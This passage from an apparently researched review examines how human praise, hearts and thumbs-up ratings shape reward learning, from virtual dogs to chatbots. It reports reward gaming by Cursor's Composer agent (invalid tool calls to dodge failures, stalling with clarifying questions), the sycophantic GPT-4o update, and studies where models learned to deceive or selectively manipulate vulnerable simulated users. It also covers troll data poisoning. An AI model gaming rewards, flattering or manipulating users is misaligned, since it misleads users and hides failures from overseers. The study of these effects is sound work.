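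About 70% of the rewards were positive, and most participants favored praise even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly. Some said they thought the robot would learn better from encouragement. Participants also adapted to the robot. Many stopped sending messages about objects once they noticed the messages had no special effect, and participants gave more feedback overall as they saw it working. According to the MIT Media Lab's project summary, *Sophie's Kitchen*, agents designed around these habits learned faster.

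In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked what happens when a learner takes praise literally. In their example, an owner wants a dog called Fido to walk along a path into the house. The owner gives him a biscuit for each step in the right direction and nothing for a step back.

Suppose that each biscuit is worth 1 to Fido, that training ends when he enters the house, and that he values a reward 10% less for each step he has to wait. When he reaches the last tile before the door, he has two options:

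- Going in earns 1 biscuit, and then there are no more.
- Stepping back earns nothing, but the next step forward earns a biscuit, and he can repeat this forever. The total value is 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, which comes to about 4.74.

If Fido only wants biscuits, he will walk back and forth in front of the door. The owner could prevent this by punishing every step back by more than 0.71, making going in worth more than 4.74, or giving a biscuit only for going in. But if Fido takes each biscuit to mean "that was the right move", he learns from the owner's original feedback that he should always move toward the house, and he goes in.

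In the first experiment, 39 people trained virtual dogs on a similar task, with feedback that ranged from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). All but three gave feedback that would reward a dog for going around in circles. In one six-step loop, up the path and back through a forbidden garden, the rewards exceeded the punishments by 1.2 on average. The researchers also asked participants which sequences of rewards and punishments a dog would like, to check that participants themselves would expect a dog to enjoy the loop.

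People might create such loops by accident and remove them once a dog starts to circle. To test this, Ho and colleagues had participants train dogs that actually learned from the feedback. Some dogs maximized reward, while others treated feedback as evidence about which behavior the trainer had in mind. Participants easily taught the whole task to the second kind. They taught the reward-maximizing dogs to stay on the path but generally could not get them to go into the house, and they still did not reduce the rewards that kept these dogs circling. In simulations, the same algorithms learned the task from a trainer who used rewards as incentives, so the algorithms alone do not explain the failure.

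Sophie also maximized reward, but 17 of the 18 participants succeeded in teaching her to bake. One likely reason is that some baking steps, such as adding eggs to batter, can't be undone, so she had fewer chances to repeat a step for more praise. Participants could also train her for as long as they liked. Treating praise as a reward to maximize does more harm when a learner can undo its progress and earn the same praise again.

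### Praise for getting better

People's feedback also depends on what they have come to expect. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues had people train a virtual dog that had already taken the same route to its goal twice. The route was bad (straight through a forbidden area), alright (a detour around it) or good (the shortest permitted way). On the third attempt, every dog took the detour, and participants rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

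| What the dog did before | Average feedback for the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad route | +9.8 |
| Alright route | −18.3 |
| Good route | −10.8 |

Participants tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it when it wasn't. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human feedback resembles the advantage, which is the value of an action minus the value of what the learner usually does. If the three routes are worth 0, 5 and 10, a dog that takes the detour should get +5 if it usually takes the bad route, 0 if it usually takes the detour and −5 if it usually takes the good route. An algorithm that treated these numbers as the detour's value would get three contradictory results, although the trainer's opinion of the detour never changed.

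The experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. Under the formula, dogs that repeated the detour should have received feedback of about zero, but participants punished them at least as much as dogs that had gotten worse. Perhaps people also punish a lack of progress. Trainers may also use different schemes. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that an algorithm MacGlashan and colleagues had built for this kind of feedback could perform poorly under three feedback schemes, including the one it was designed for.

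### Showing how it's done

People also act differently when demonstrating a task than when just doing it. Someone walking home might brush past a flowerbed but take a wide turn around it when showing a robot the way. In two experiments reported in *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues found that people systematically modify their actions when they intend to teach. In later work, Ho, Cushman and colleagues describe how pauses, repetitions and exaggerations can show an observer which parts of an action matter.

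A learner that doesn't recognize when people are teaching it can be helped or harmed, depending on the kind of data. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer someone's goals from their actions, assuming that the person is simply pursuing those goals. In the 2016 experiments, even standard methods of this kind learned better from people who were trying to teach. Taken literally, the wide turn suggests that the person likes long walks or greatly fears flowers, but an exaggerated demonstration can also make the goal easier to identify. A generous trainer's rewards, by contrast, can make a literal learner miss the goal entirely.

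### From virtual dogs to language models

The experiments with Sophie and the virtual dogs used simple learners and very small tasks, so they can't show how often the same mistakes occur in chatbots. Language also gives people a better way to say what they mean. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) notes that people don't usually provide classical reinforcement, and studies when they would give an instruction and when they would describe something instead. In the chat logs that Liu and colleagues labeled, users likewise mostly rephrased or corrected and seldom praised.

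Kleine Buening and colleagues ran the closest recent test with language models. Their method uses a user's reply as information about what the answer should have been, not as a score. Their results show that replies are useful when treated this way. But the results don't show whether users were praising improvement, offering encouragement or giving their true opinion, because the researchers didn't vary what users believed about the model.

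The older results suggest treating a thumbs-up with more caution than a paired comparison, because a thumbs-up has no fixed point of comparison. A user may give one to a mediocre answer because the previous three were worse, and withhold it from a good answer because they have come to expect good ones. Paired comparisons have less of this problem, since the rater judges both answers against each other at the same time. They are also less likely to teach a model to repeat steps without making progress, provided that raters compare finished work. That risk is greater for an agent that receives approval throughout a task with many steps, because it could earn more approval by prolonging the task than by finishing it.

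Meta's training of its chatbot to collect hearts is a partial parallel. Users who sent a heart as a warm goodbye were openly and clearly expressing themselves to what they treated as a conversation partner, but the reward model used only the number of hearts, not what users meant by them.

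## What users of deployed systems do

Meta's users sent hearts in a real product for their own reasons, but most of the other evidence so far comes from settings that researchers built. Only some of those patterns also appear in real use. People write to chatbots less politely than to other people, correct them far more often than they praise them, and occasionally teach them badly on purpose. Selfishness toward machines is much harder to find, because chatbot users seldom have anything to divide with the chatbot.

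### Corrections, praise and what a model can learn from them

Much of the public research on chatbot users relies on two collections of about a million conversations each. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where visitors try out and compare language models. WildChat comes from a free chatbot service whose users agreed to share their conversations.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, examined 300 LMSYS conversations with more than one exchange. They excluded those that were offensive or not in English, and found feedback in 77 of the remaining 223. Users rephrased the request in 37 of the 101 pieces of feedback, said the answer was wrong in 31, asked for something it had left out in 24, and responded positively in only nine.

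Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that users correct a chatbot more often than they thank it because a correction gets them a better answer, while thanks get them nothing. A satisfied user can leave without saying anything. The shortage of praise therefore doesn't show that most answers were bad. It also doesn't show that people are colder to machines than to other people, because nobody measured how often the same users would have thanked a person.

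To test whether such feedback is useful for training, the researchers had a language model search the rest of the collection, where it found more than 170,000 examples. Only 43% of the passages it picked out were correct when checked against the hand-labeled conversations. The researchers trained three small models on about 8,400 examples of positive feedback. A human judge preferred the trained models' answers to those of the original models in 69% to 82% of comparisons.

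Most of this gain probably did not come from praise. The original models had no special training in conversation, so any chat data might have helped. When the researchers trained the largest model on randomly chosen conversations instead, GPT-4 rated its answers better than the original's 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the model trained on praised answers.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of users' complaints helps in training models. They had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, sometimes showing it the complaint and sometimes not, and trained two smaller models on the results. Including the complaint raised the smaller models' scores in three of four comparisons on a test with short, simple questions, but lowered them in all four on a test with longer, more detailed requests. One explanation they offer is that a model trained to guess at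 unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely.

Praise also meant different things in the two collections. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were of higher quality than average, perhaps because users were thanking the chatbot for handling a hard task well. In LMSYS they were of lower quality than average, partly because many were attempts to elicit harmful answers. The difference makes sense because LMSYS users were mostly testing the models, while WildChat users were doing their own tasks. A model that learns from the word "great" can distinguish these purposes only if the rest of the conversation reveals them.

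### Who gives feedback

Feedback comes from the users who choose to give it, and their share varies widely. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, opened to adults in the United States in 2022, had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Xu, Ju and colleagues analyzed 227,637 of its conversations in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023).

| Source | What counts as feedback | How common it was |
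|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | A heart | About 0.1% of messages |
| BlenderBot 3 | Thumbs up or down | About 4.5% of messages, from 31% of users |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Praise, complaints or rephrasing in a later message | 77 of 223 conversations |

The small group who respond may want different things from everyone else. Suppose 90 of 100 users prefer brisk answers but never press a button, while the other 10 like warm answers and send hearts. Every heart will then favor warmth, no matter how many the company collects. Han and colleagues found that hearts were concentrated in certain uses of Meta's chatbot, including emotional bonding, recommendations and personal writing. A programmer who got a correct answer and closed the window counted as not having sent a heart.

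People also choose whether to take part in a public dataset. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), WildChat's creators collected its conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 through Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. People who visit such a site and agree to share their chats are probably more technical than the average user and less likely to bring up something private.

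Products add another filter by deciding what to show. Cursor's code-suggestion model makes a prediction after each keystroke, but Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the editor displays only the predictions in which the model is confident enough, so programmers can't accept or reject the others.

Public rankings of AI models rely on visitors' votes between anonymous answers, but some voters may care which model wins. Anyone who can recognize a model by its style can vote for it every time, whatever the quality of its answer, and these votes look the same as sincere ones.

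### How people write to chatbots

Customer service is a rare chance to compare messages to machines with messages to people, because customers bring similar problems to both. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) made this comparison at Amazon, using a language model to score customers' messages from 1 to 5 on six qualities.

| Quality | Messages to people compared with messages to chatbots |
|---|---|
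| Politeness and formality | +14.5% |
| Grammar | +5.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +1.4% |
| Useful information | −0.5% (not significant) |
| Clarity of the request | −0.5% (not significant) |
| Strength of emotion | −0.9% (not significant) |

Customers were blunter with chatbots than with people but told the chatbots just as much about what they needed. This supports learning from the content of requests. However, politeness should not be treated as a sign of satisfaction, and these messages are not good evidence of how customers usually speak to people.

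Zhang and Yu did not randomly assign customers to a person or a chatbot. Customers with a delicate problem may have been more likely to end up with a person, and might have written more carefully anyway. An earlier study they cite, of a chat service that combined people and software, gives better evidence that the partner matters. When users knew that people were involved, they wrote longer messages with more complex sentences, mainly to make a good impression.

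Being blunt with an AI assistant also doesn't imply hostility. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found that about 95% of the people it studied took a neutral tone with an AI assistant, just under 5% were polite and 0.14% were impolite. The paper's explanation is that people may see the assistant as a tool and care more about efficiency than manners.

Some users seem to become more polite during a conversation. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found that thanks became more common up to the fourth turn and then leveled off. People usually say "please" when they first ask another person for something, but chatbot users often didn't. The paper suggests that people start out as if they were using a search engine and gradually adopt the habits of human conversation. But the users who keep chatting until the fourth turn may have been more sociable from the start.

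In everyday use, these differences are the closest parallel to the machine penalty. Users leave out courtesies that a machine presumably can't appreciate, much as players in the money games kept money that a machine couldn't use. The parallel is loose, though, because leaving out "please" leaves nobody worse off, and people also drop it with close friends.

### Users who teach badly on purpose

The Twitter users who taught Microsoft's Tay to post racist messages wanted it to learn the wrong thing; they were not careless or selfish. Such behavior depends on the setting. As an example, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) contrasts Tay with Xiaoice, Microsoft's chatbot in China.

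*BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes Meta's plan to keep improving its chatbot from public conversations, and warns that this requires learning methods that can withstand hostile users. Xu and colleagues later classed a conversation as hostile if a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about a quarter of the conversations met this threshold. Paid raters judged 75% of users' messages in ordinary conversations to be good, but only 46% in hostile ones.

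The users' feedback was more reliable than their rudeness might suggest. Xu and colleagues had raters judge the chatbot's messages and compared those judgments with users' reactions.

| User's reaction to the message | Raters called it good, all conversations | Raters called it good, hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 90% | 81% |
| No reaction | 83% | 77% |
| Thumbs down: other reason | 71% | 66% |
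| Thumbs down: nonsensical | 53% | 48% |
| Thumbs down: inappropriate | 46% | 50% |
| Thumbs down: off topic | 38% | 36% |

Even in hostile conversations, raters were more likely to approve of messages that users liked and less likely to approve of messages that users disliked, so someone can insult a chatbot and still rate it honestly. Developers learned fairly little from a thumbs-up, because raters also approved of most messages that got no reaction. They learned more from a thumbs-down, though raters often disagreed with it.

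Ju and colleagues built a test called SafetyMix to find out how much damage dishonest users can do. They took messages that paid workers had labeled safe or unsafe and assigned them to imaginary users, about ten messages each. Some users were "helpers", whose labels were correct, and others were "trolls", who mislabeled messages in various ways. A classifier then learned from 200 of the labels and sorted new messages.

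To filter out the trolls, the researchers split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and compared its predictions with the users' labels in the remaining part. They repeated this until they had checked every label. They could then remove each label that differed from the prediction, every user with too many such labels, or both. The table gives the classifier's error rate after training.

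| Users in the training data | No filter | Remove labels | Remove users | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers only | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Half trolls who reverse most labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% |
| Half trolls who often label at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% |
| Half trolls who call everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Half trolls who post only disguised abuse and call it safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% |

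Removing both suspicious users and suspicious individual labels worked best overall. A troll's labels look more suspicious together than one at a time, but removing every suspicious user discards the correct labels that some trolls provide. For trolls who reversed most labels, the combined filter came close to the 8% error rate that would have been possible with perfect knowledge of the trolls.

The method fails in the last row, where the trolls sent only abuse that was hard to recognize, such as an insult without any offensive words, and labeled it safe. Every filter made the classifier worse. Ju and colleagues suggest this may be partly because nobody in the data had labeled such messages correctly, so the model had no correct labels to compare with the trolls' labels.

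They also tried a version of the filter on 527 messages from real BlenderBot 3 conversations. Considering a user's other messages made it easier to find bad ones, but finding bad messages is a different problem from finding dishonest ratings.

Xu and colleagues raised the accuracy of their reward model from 80.7% to 82.0% by applying user-level filtering to real thumbs data. A reward model trained on about a quarter as many labels from paid raters reached 88.8%. But paid raters also supplied the correct answers for this test, so users' judgments counted as errors whenever they differed from the raters', even if the users knew better what they had wanted from the conversation.

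All of these filters treat disagreement with the general pattern as a sign of bad faith, so they could remove a sincere user with unusual tastes. They would also miss a habit that nearly everyone shares. If most people were less generous to machines than to each other, for example, the filters would treat that as normal.

### Users who like to be pleased

Ordinary users who enjoy agreeable answers can cause as much trouble as trolls. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

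OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also thinks the thumbs data probably amplified the problem, since users sometimes favor more agreeable answers. But this was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not describe a version trained without the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from users' ratings.

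OpenAI also relied on users' reactions in its tests before the launch. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future launches over such concerns even when trials with users look good.

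The users who pressed thumbs-up probably did like the answer, but someone can enjoy hearing that a reckless plan is brilliant and still not want an adviser who says so. Nothing in this episode suggests that people misreported their reactions or valued ChatGPT less because it was a machine. People may reward human flatterers in the same way, but a record of button presses can't show whether they do.

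Han and colleagues at Meta measured the downside of pleasing users more directly. They trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to users' heart reactions. A reward model trained on paid raters' judgments scored the versions for helpfulness.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.7% |
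| 0.1 | +10% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Safety scores fell in both versions trained using hearts. One reason may be that users seldom send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request, so the reward model sometimes penalized valid refusals. Removing unsafe examples from the training data barely helped, and the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to limit the damage.

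The versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, which fits users' habit of sending a heart as a goodbye. Training on other signs of satisfaction can have the opposite effect. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) optimized a chatbot's messages for signs such as whether the user replied and how long the reply was. Annotators preferred several of the resulting chatbots to the original. But optimizing for a reply produced the most controversial messages, possibly because provoking people keeps them talking. A signal that combined longer conversations with a lack of negative sentiment led to more off-topic questions. Companies might use either hearts or replies as evidence that people are satisfied, even though training on hearts led a chatbot to end conversations and training on replies led one to prolong them.

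*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), another account of training on users' behavior at Meta, reports a more cautious approach. The developers trained models to predict many kinds of user behavior, including emoji reactions and requests for a new answer. They found only two reliable enough to use: whether the user would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up. They used these only to select examples for further training. The paper calls effective use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question.

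### Gaming the signals in a live product

Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, with reinforcement learning on live user signals. Composer's users are programmers who can soon see whether the code runs, so flattery should work less well on them. In a live comparison, Jackson and colleagues found that the newly trained version's edits stayed in users' code 2.3% more often and that users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

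Composer also learned to exploit the way Cursor calculated rewards. The agent has to call a tool to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid bad rewards by making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Asking is sometimes right, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

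In both cases, Composer would have learned the wrong lesson even if every user had behaved honestly. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes gaming the reward more likely but also easier to detect, because users with real work to do will notice. This is plausible for code that fails, but less convincing for the clarifying questions, where Cursor found the problem through its own monitoring. Users may also keep code because they never checked it, so an edit with a hidden security flaw can stay in place as long as a good one.

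### Simulations of easily influenced users

Companies can't easily experiment with vulnerable users, so researchers have simulated them with language models. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a small language model as a therapist in about 20,000 conversations. Some of the simulated clients were "biased" and might, for example, want support for going back to heavy drinking. Each client rated the therapist, and the researchers trained the therapist model on the 10,000 conversations with the highest ratings. They then tested it for deception on unrelated questions.

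| Share of biased clients | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|
| 0% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 30.5% |
| 20% | 28.8% |
| 50% | 33.5% |
| 100% | 36.5% |

Before this training, the rate was 26.9%. Hu and colleagues conclude that 10% biased clients are enough to make a model more deceptive, but their table supports this only weakly. The published percentages imply a test of about 180 questions, so the difference between 0% and 10% biased clients is roughly five answers. The rate was also lower with 20% biased clients than with 10%. The increases at 50% and 100% are more convincing. However, honesty declined on a second test with as few as 5% biased clients.

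In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for better ratings. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations would probably see nothing wrong.

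The 2% and 10% figures are not estimates of how many such users it would take to change a real product, because simulated users can differ sharply from real ones. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, for instance, language models playing users were always polite, which almost none of the people were. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulations miss much of the diversity of human feedback. But to target a minority, a model only needs to identify from a conversation who is likely to reward bad behavior. A product that remembers its users gives the model more information to do this with, and OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

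## What a reward model can and cannot infer from such behavior

Interaction data usually contains a user's choice but not the reasons for it. A reward model has to infer the person's values from that choice, and quite different values can produce the same choice. A simple model of how people choose helps show which of those values a developer could tell apart.

### A simple model of choice

Suppose that someone can give up money to benefit another party, which may be a person or a machine, while a system learns from the decision. Each option's value to them is

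own payoff + w × other party's payoff + value of influencing the system + noise

The weight w is what £1 in the other party's hands is worth to the decision maker, and it can depend on who that party is. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution behind the Bradley–Terry model, the probability P of choosing the generous option is given by

ln[P / (1 − P)] = k × (w × b − c + v)

Here c is what the person gives up by being generous, and b is what the other party gains. The term v is the extra value the person places on the generous option because of its effect on the system, and it is negative if they would rather teach the system something else. The number k measures how consistently the person picks the option they value more.

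Suppose giving up £1 brings the other party £3, and k is 1. Someone with a w of 0.5 and no interest in influencing the system has log-odds of giving of 0.5, so they give 62% of the time. With a w of 0.2, they would give 40% of the time. But someone with a w of 0.5 who also wants to teach the system not to expect gifts (a v of −0.9) would give 40% of the time too.

An experimenter can do better by changing the payoffs. If they double the cost and keep the benefit the same, they can calculate k from the change in the log-odds. They can then calculate w by changing the benefit. Von Schenk and colleagues estimated their participants' weights by varying the payoffs. Chat logs contain no such payoffs, so developers can't use this method on them.

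The amount of noise in people's choices is uncertain when their payoffs are unknown. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies reward models that estimate both an answer's average reward and how much that reward varies. Multiplying both by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine either one. A 60–40 split between two answers could come from a small difference in reward that people perceive clearly or a large one that they perceive poorly.

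### Three readings of low generosity

Suppose an experimenter has measured w well and found that it is lower for machines. The lower weight could accurately reflect what people value, or it could be a lapse from values they would endorse on reflection. If the experimenter left out v, people could also be acting strategically in a way that looks like a low weight.

One reason to think this behavior accurately reflects people's values is that their generosity follows facts that seem morally relevant. Von Schenk and colleagues' participants, for example, would give up money to benefit another person, but not to benefit a machine whose winnings went to nobody. In a survey that von Schenk and colleagues cite, 299 people rated their agreement that machines need or desire money at 26 out of 100 on average, compared with 83 for humans. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) notes that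 social norms often apply differently to machines, so people may cooperate with a machine without feeling the same obligations toward it as toward a person. On this reading, the data accurately show how people want to treat machines, but shouldn't be used to predict how they want to treat one another.

The explanation that participants' choices accurately reflect their values is less convincing when a person collects the machine's winnings. Participants were still less generous in that case than they were to a person they dealt with directly, although the money was worth as much to whoever received it. The best argument for calling this difference a lapse is that few people would defend it if someone pointed it out. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that a machine in the middle makes the recipient feel more distant. The self-serving beliefs they found about where the money goes also fit the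 view that the difference is a lapse, since someone who relies on a convenient falsehood might choose differently once corrected.

But calling a choice a lapse requires some evidence of what the person endorses. Dvorak and colleagues asked participants how much they cared about equality, and their ratings averaged 3.26 out of 4 when a person decided and 2.99 when ChatGPT decided on that person's behalf. Participants admitted to caring less, which suggests that some would stand by their choices, though they answered after choosing. A better test would be to tell people exactly who loses money and see whether they change their choices.

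Even clear evidence of a lapse would not settle the moral question of whether an AI should act on what people want or on what they would want if they knew the truth. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, raises this question with the example of someone who wants to smoke only because they falsely believe it is harmless. It also arises for a system that learns from people who wrongly think nobody gets a machine's money.

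The best evidence that people sometimes act strategically is that their choices change when the only difference is that a system is learning from them. Treiman and colleagues' participants rejected more unfair offers when they knew they were training an AI, although the money on offer in each round was the same. But strategy can't explain most of the low generosity toward machines, because people also gave machines less in one-shot games where nothing was learning from them.

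A developer should use the same data differently under each reading. If low generosity accurately reflects what people value, the developer should keep the data and record who was affected by each choice. If it is a lapse, the developer needs to know what people would choose with better information. If it is strategic, the choices may reveal how people want the system to behave, which could be more useful than knowing how they behave themselves.

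### The view that no single value lies behind the choices

All three readings assume that people have a weight that they report, fall short of or disguise. Critics who think that people make up their preferences on the spot reject this assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) collect some supporting evidence in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. In other studies, people assessed their own values differently when the order of the questions changed, and some changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side.

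If this view is right, the weight a person gives a machine's payoff exists only in a particular context, so it makes little sense to ask which context reveals the true weight. A developer who trains on choices people make when interacting with other people rather than machines is then deciding how the system should behave, and can't claim to have discovered what users really want.

De Font-Reaulx gives a reason not to go that far. He argues that people hold many of their values because of other, more basic ones. For instance, someone may value a flu vaccine only because they don't want the flu. If they turn down the vaccine after learning they are already immune, their basic value hasn't changed. Similarly, someone who cares about other people's welfare will share money with a person and keep it from a machine that can't use it. This behavior depends on context, but a single stable value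 explains it.

An ordinary reward function leaves out this kind of reasoning because it scores "vaccinated" without recording why. The idea that people construct their preferences is more persuasive for differences that no reason supports, such as the effect of irrelevant digits. The machine penalty seems to be partly supported by reasons and partly not, since most, but not all, of it disappears when a person collects the money.

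### An example from published cooperation rates

In Dvorak and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, 56% of participants cooperated when a person decided and 49% when ChatGPT did. If a developer fitted one reward model to each set of choices, the reward for cooperating would exceed the reward for defecting by

ln(0.56 / 0.44) = 0.24 with people

ln(0.49 / 0.51) = −0.04 with ChatGPT

A system that always picked the more likely action would cooperate after learning from the first dataset and defect after learning from the second, even though the same people made both sets of choices.

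This is an illustration, not a forecast of what a real system would do. The system's choice changes in the prisoner's dilemma because the two rates happen to fall on either side of 50%. In the stag hunt, cooperation fell by a similar amount, from 76% to 70%, but the log-odds are both positive (1.15 and 0.85), so the system would cooperate either way. Even the negative sign in the prisoner's dilemma is uncertain, because with 1,936 people the 95% confidence interval around 49% runs from about 47% to 51%. Developers also don't train chatbots on a single game, and a language model usually samples answers in proportion to their probabilities instead of always giving the most likely one.

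The weights inferred from these rates also depend on how noisy we assume the choices are. If participants think the other side is equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperating in this game lowers their own expected payoff by 2.5 units and raises the other side's by 4.5. With k at 1, the two rates then imply a w of 0.61 for people and 0.55 for ChatGPT. With noisier choices and k at 0.2, the same rates imply 0.82 and 0.51, a gap five times as large.

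Participants rated AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than humans, but this distrust can explain the drop in cooperation only if w, the weight people put on the other side's payoff, rises and falls with how kindly they expect to be treated. In this game, defecting gains a player 3 units if the other side cooperates and only 2 if it defects, while cooperating gives the other side 4 units in the first case and 5 in the second. Someone with a fixed w who expected less cooperation should therefore have cooperated more. A reward model with one fixed weight per partner would miss any such effect of expectations.

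### How a shift in labels becomes a shift in reward

Real datasets mix choices that some influence has shifted with choices it has not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give a formula for such mixtures. They are concerned with paid raters who work under stress, but the arithmetic applies to any influence that pushes choices in one direction. Let p₀ be the probability that people would choose answer A without the influence, δ the change it causes, and f the share of labels it affects. The reward model then learns from the probability

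p = p₀ + f × δ

If 20% of the labels come from people who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose A, the overall share of labels favoring A rises by 3 points. A rise from 50% to 53% increases the fitted reward gap from zero to about 0.12. The same 3 points have a larger effect on the gap when people already agree. A rise from 90% to 93% increases it by 0.39, because log-odds change faster near 0% and 100%.

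If stress shifts raters' preferences in one direction, collecting more labels won't remove the error, and employing more raters under the same conditions could make the developer overconfident. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 who share conditions, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Their labels are only as informative as those of about 48 independent raters. But nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF raters, and the idea that stress changes their preferences is still a hypothesis.

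The fitted model depends only on f × δ, the fraction of people who shift times the size of their shift, so it can't distinguish everyone shifting by 3 points from a fifth of people shifting by 15. More generally, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that when raters differ, pairwise comparisons can't determine how preferences are distributed among them. Doing so requires rankings of at least three answers. The machine penalty probably varies a lot from person to person, so this limits what a developer can do about it.

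Shifts in behavior can also cancel out. If some users reject unfair offers because they want to teach a system fairness, and an equal number accept them carelessly, the average may look normal even though it describes neither group.

### When training amplifies the shift

The next stage of training can turn a reward gap as small as 0.12 into a large change in behavior. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens in an idealized form of RLHF. In this form, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(strength × reward), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The strength is how hard training pushes toward high rewards, and it is the inverse of the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

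Their main theorem applies to any trait an answer can have. Training makes the trait more common exactly when, among the starting model's own answers to a prompt, those with the trait have a higher average value of exp(strength × reward) than those without it. If training is gentle, it is enough for answers with the trait to receive a higher average reward.

Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, and the reward model gives every agreeing answer 0.12 more than every correcting one. Agreement rises to about 22% at a strength of 1 and about 45% at a strength of 10. In the earlier example, the rates of cooperation with people and with ChatGPT differed by 7 percentage points. At a strength of 10, a system that started out cooperating half the time would cooperate 92% of the time after learning from the choices made with people and 40% after learning from those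 made with ChatGPT, a difference of 52 points.

Amplification also depends on the starting model, because training has little to amplify if the model almost never produces the trait. Strong training may make a trait more common even when gentle training would make it rarer, because a few answers with the trait that earn exceptionally high rewards can outweigh the trait's low average reward.

Shapira and colleagues then traced the reward gap back to raters. When the Bradley–Terry model fits raters' choices, agreeing answers get a higher average reward if the log-odds of preferring them to correcting answers are positive on average. Raters can prefer agreement most of the time without meeting this condition. For example, given ten equally common pairs of answers, raters might choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would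 be dangerous. They would choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but their strong preference in the tenth pair would outweigh the nine mild ones. The average log-odds would be about −0.1, and correcting answers would get the higher average reward.

To test the theory, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored all of them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for about 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score, which is another way of optimizing for reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher on average and decreased on the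 others, as the theory predicts.

The experiment supports the link between reward and behavior better than the link between raters and reward, because the researchers didn't collect the labels used to train these reward models. The proofs also assume unlimited data and perfect optimization. Still, the main theorem applies equally to sycophancy, selfish ways of dividing money, and a chatbot's cheerful goodbyes, provided that the starting model sometimes produces the behavior and the reward model scores it higher.

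### Biases that actions can't reveal

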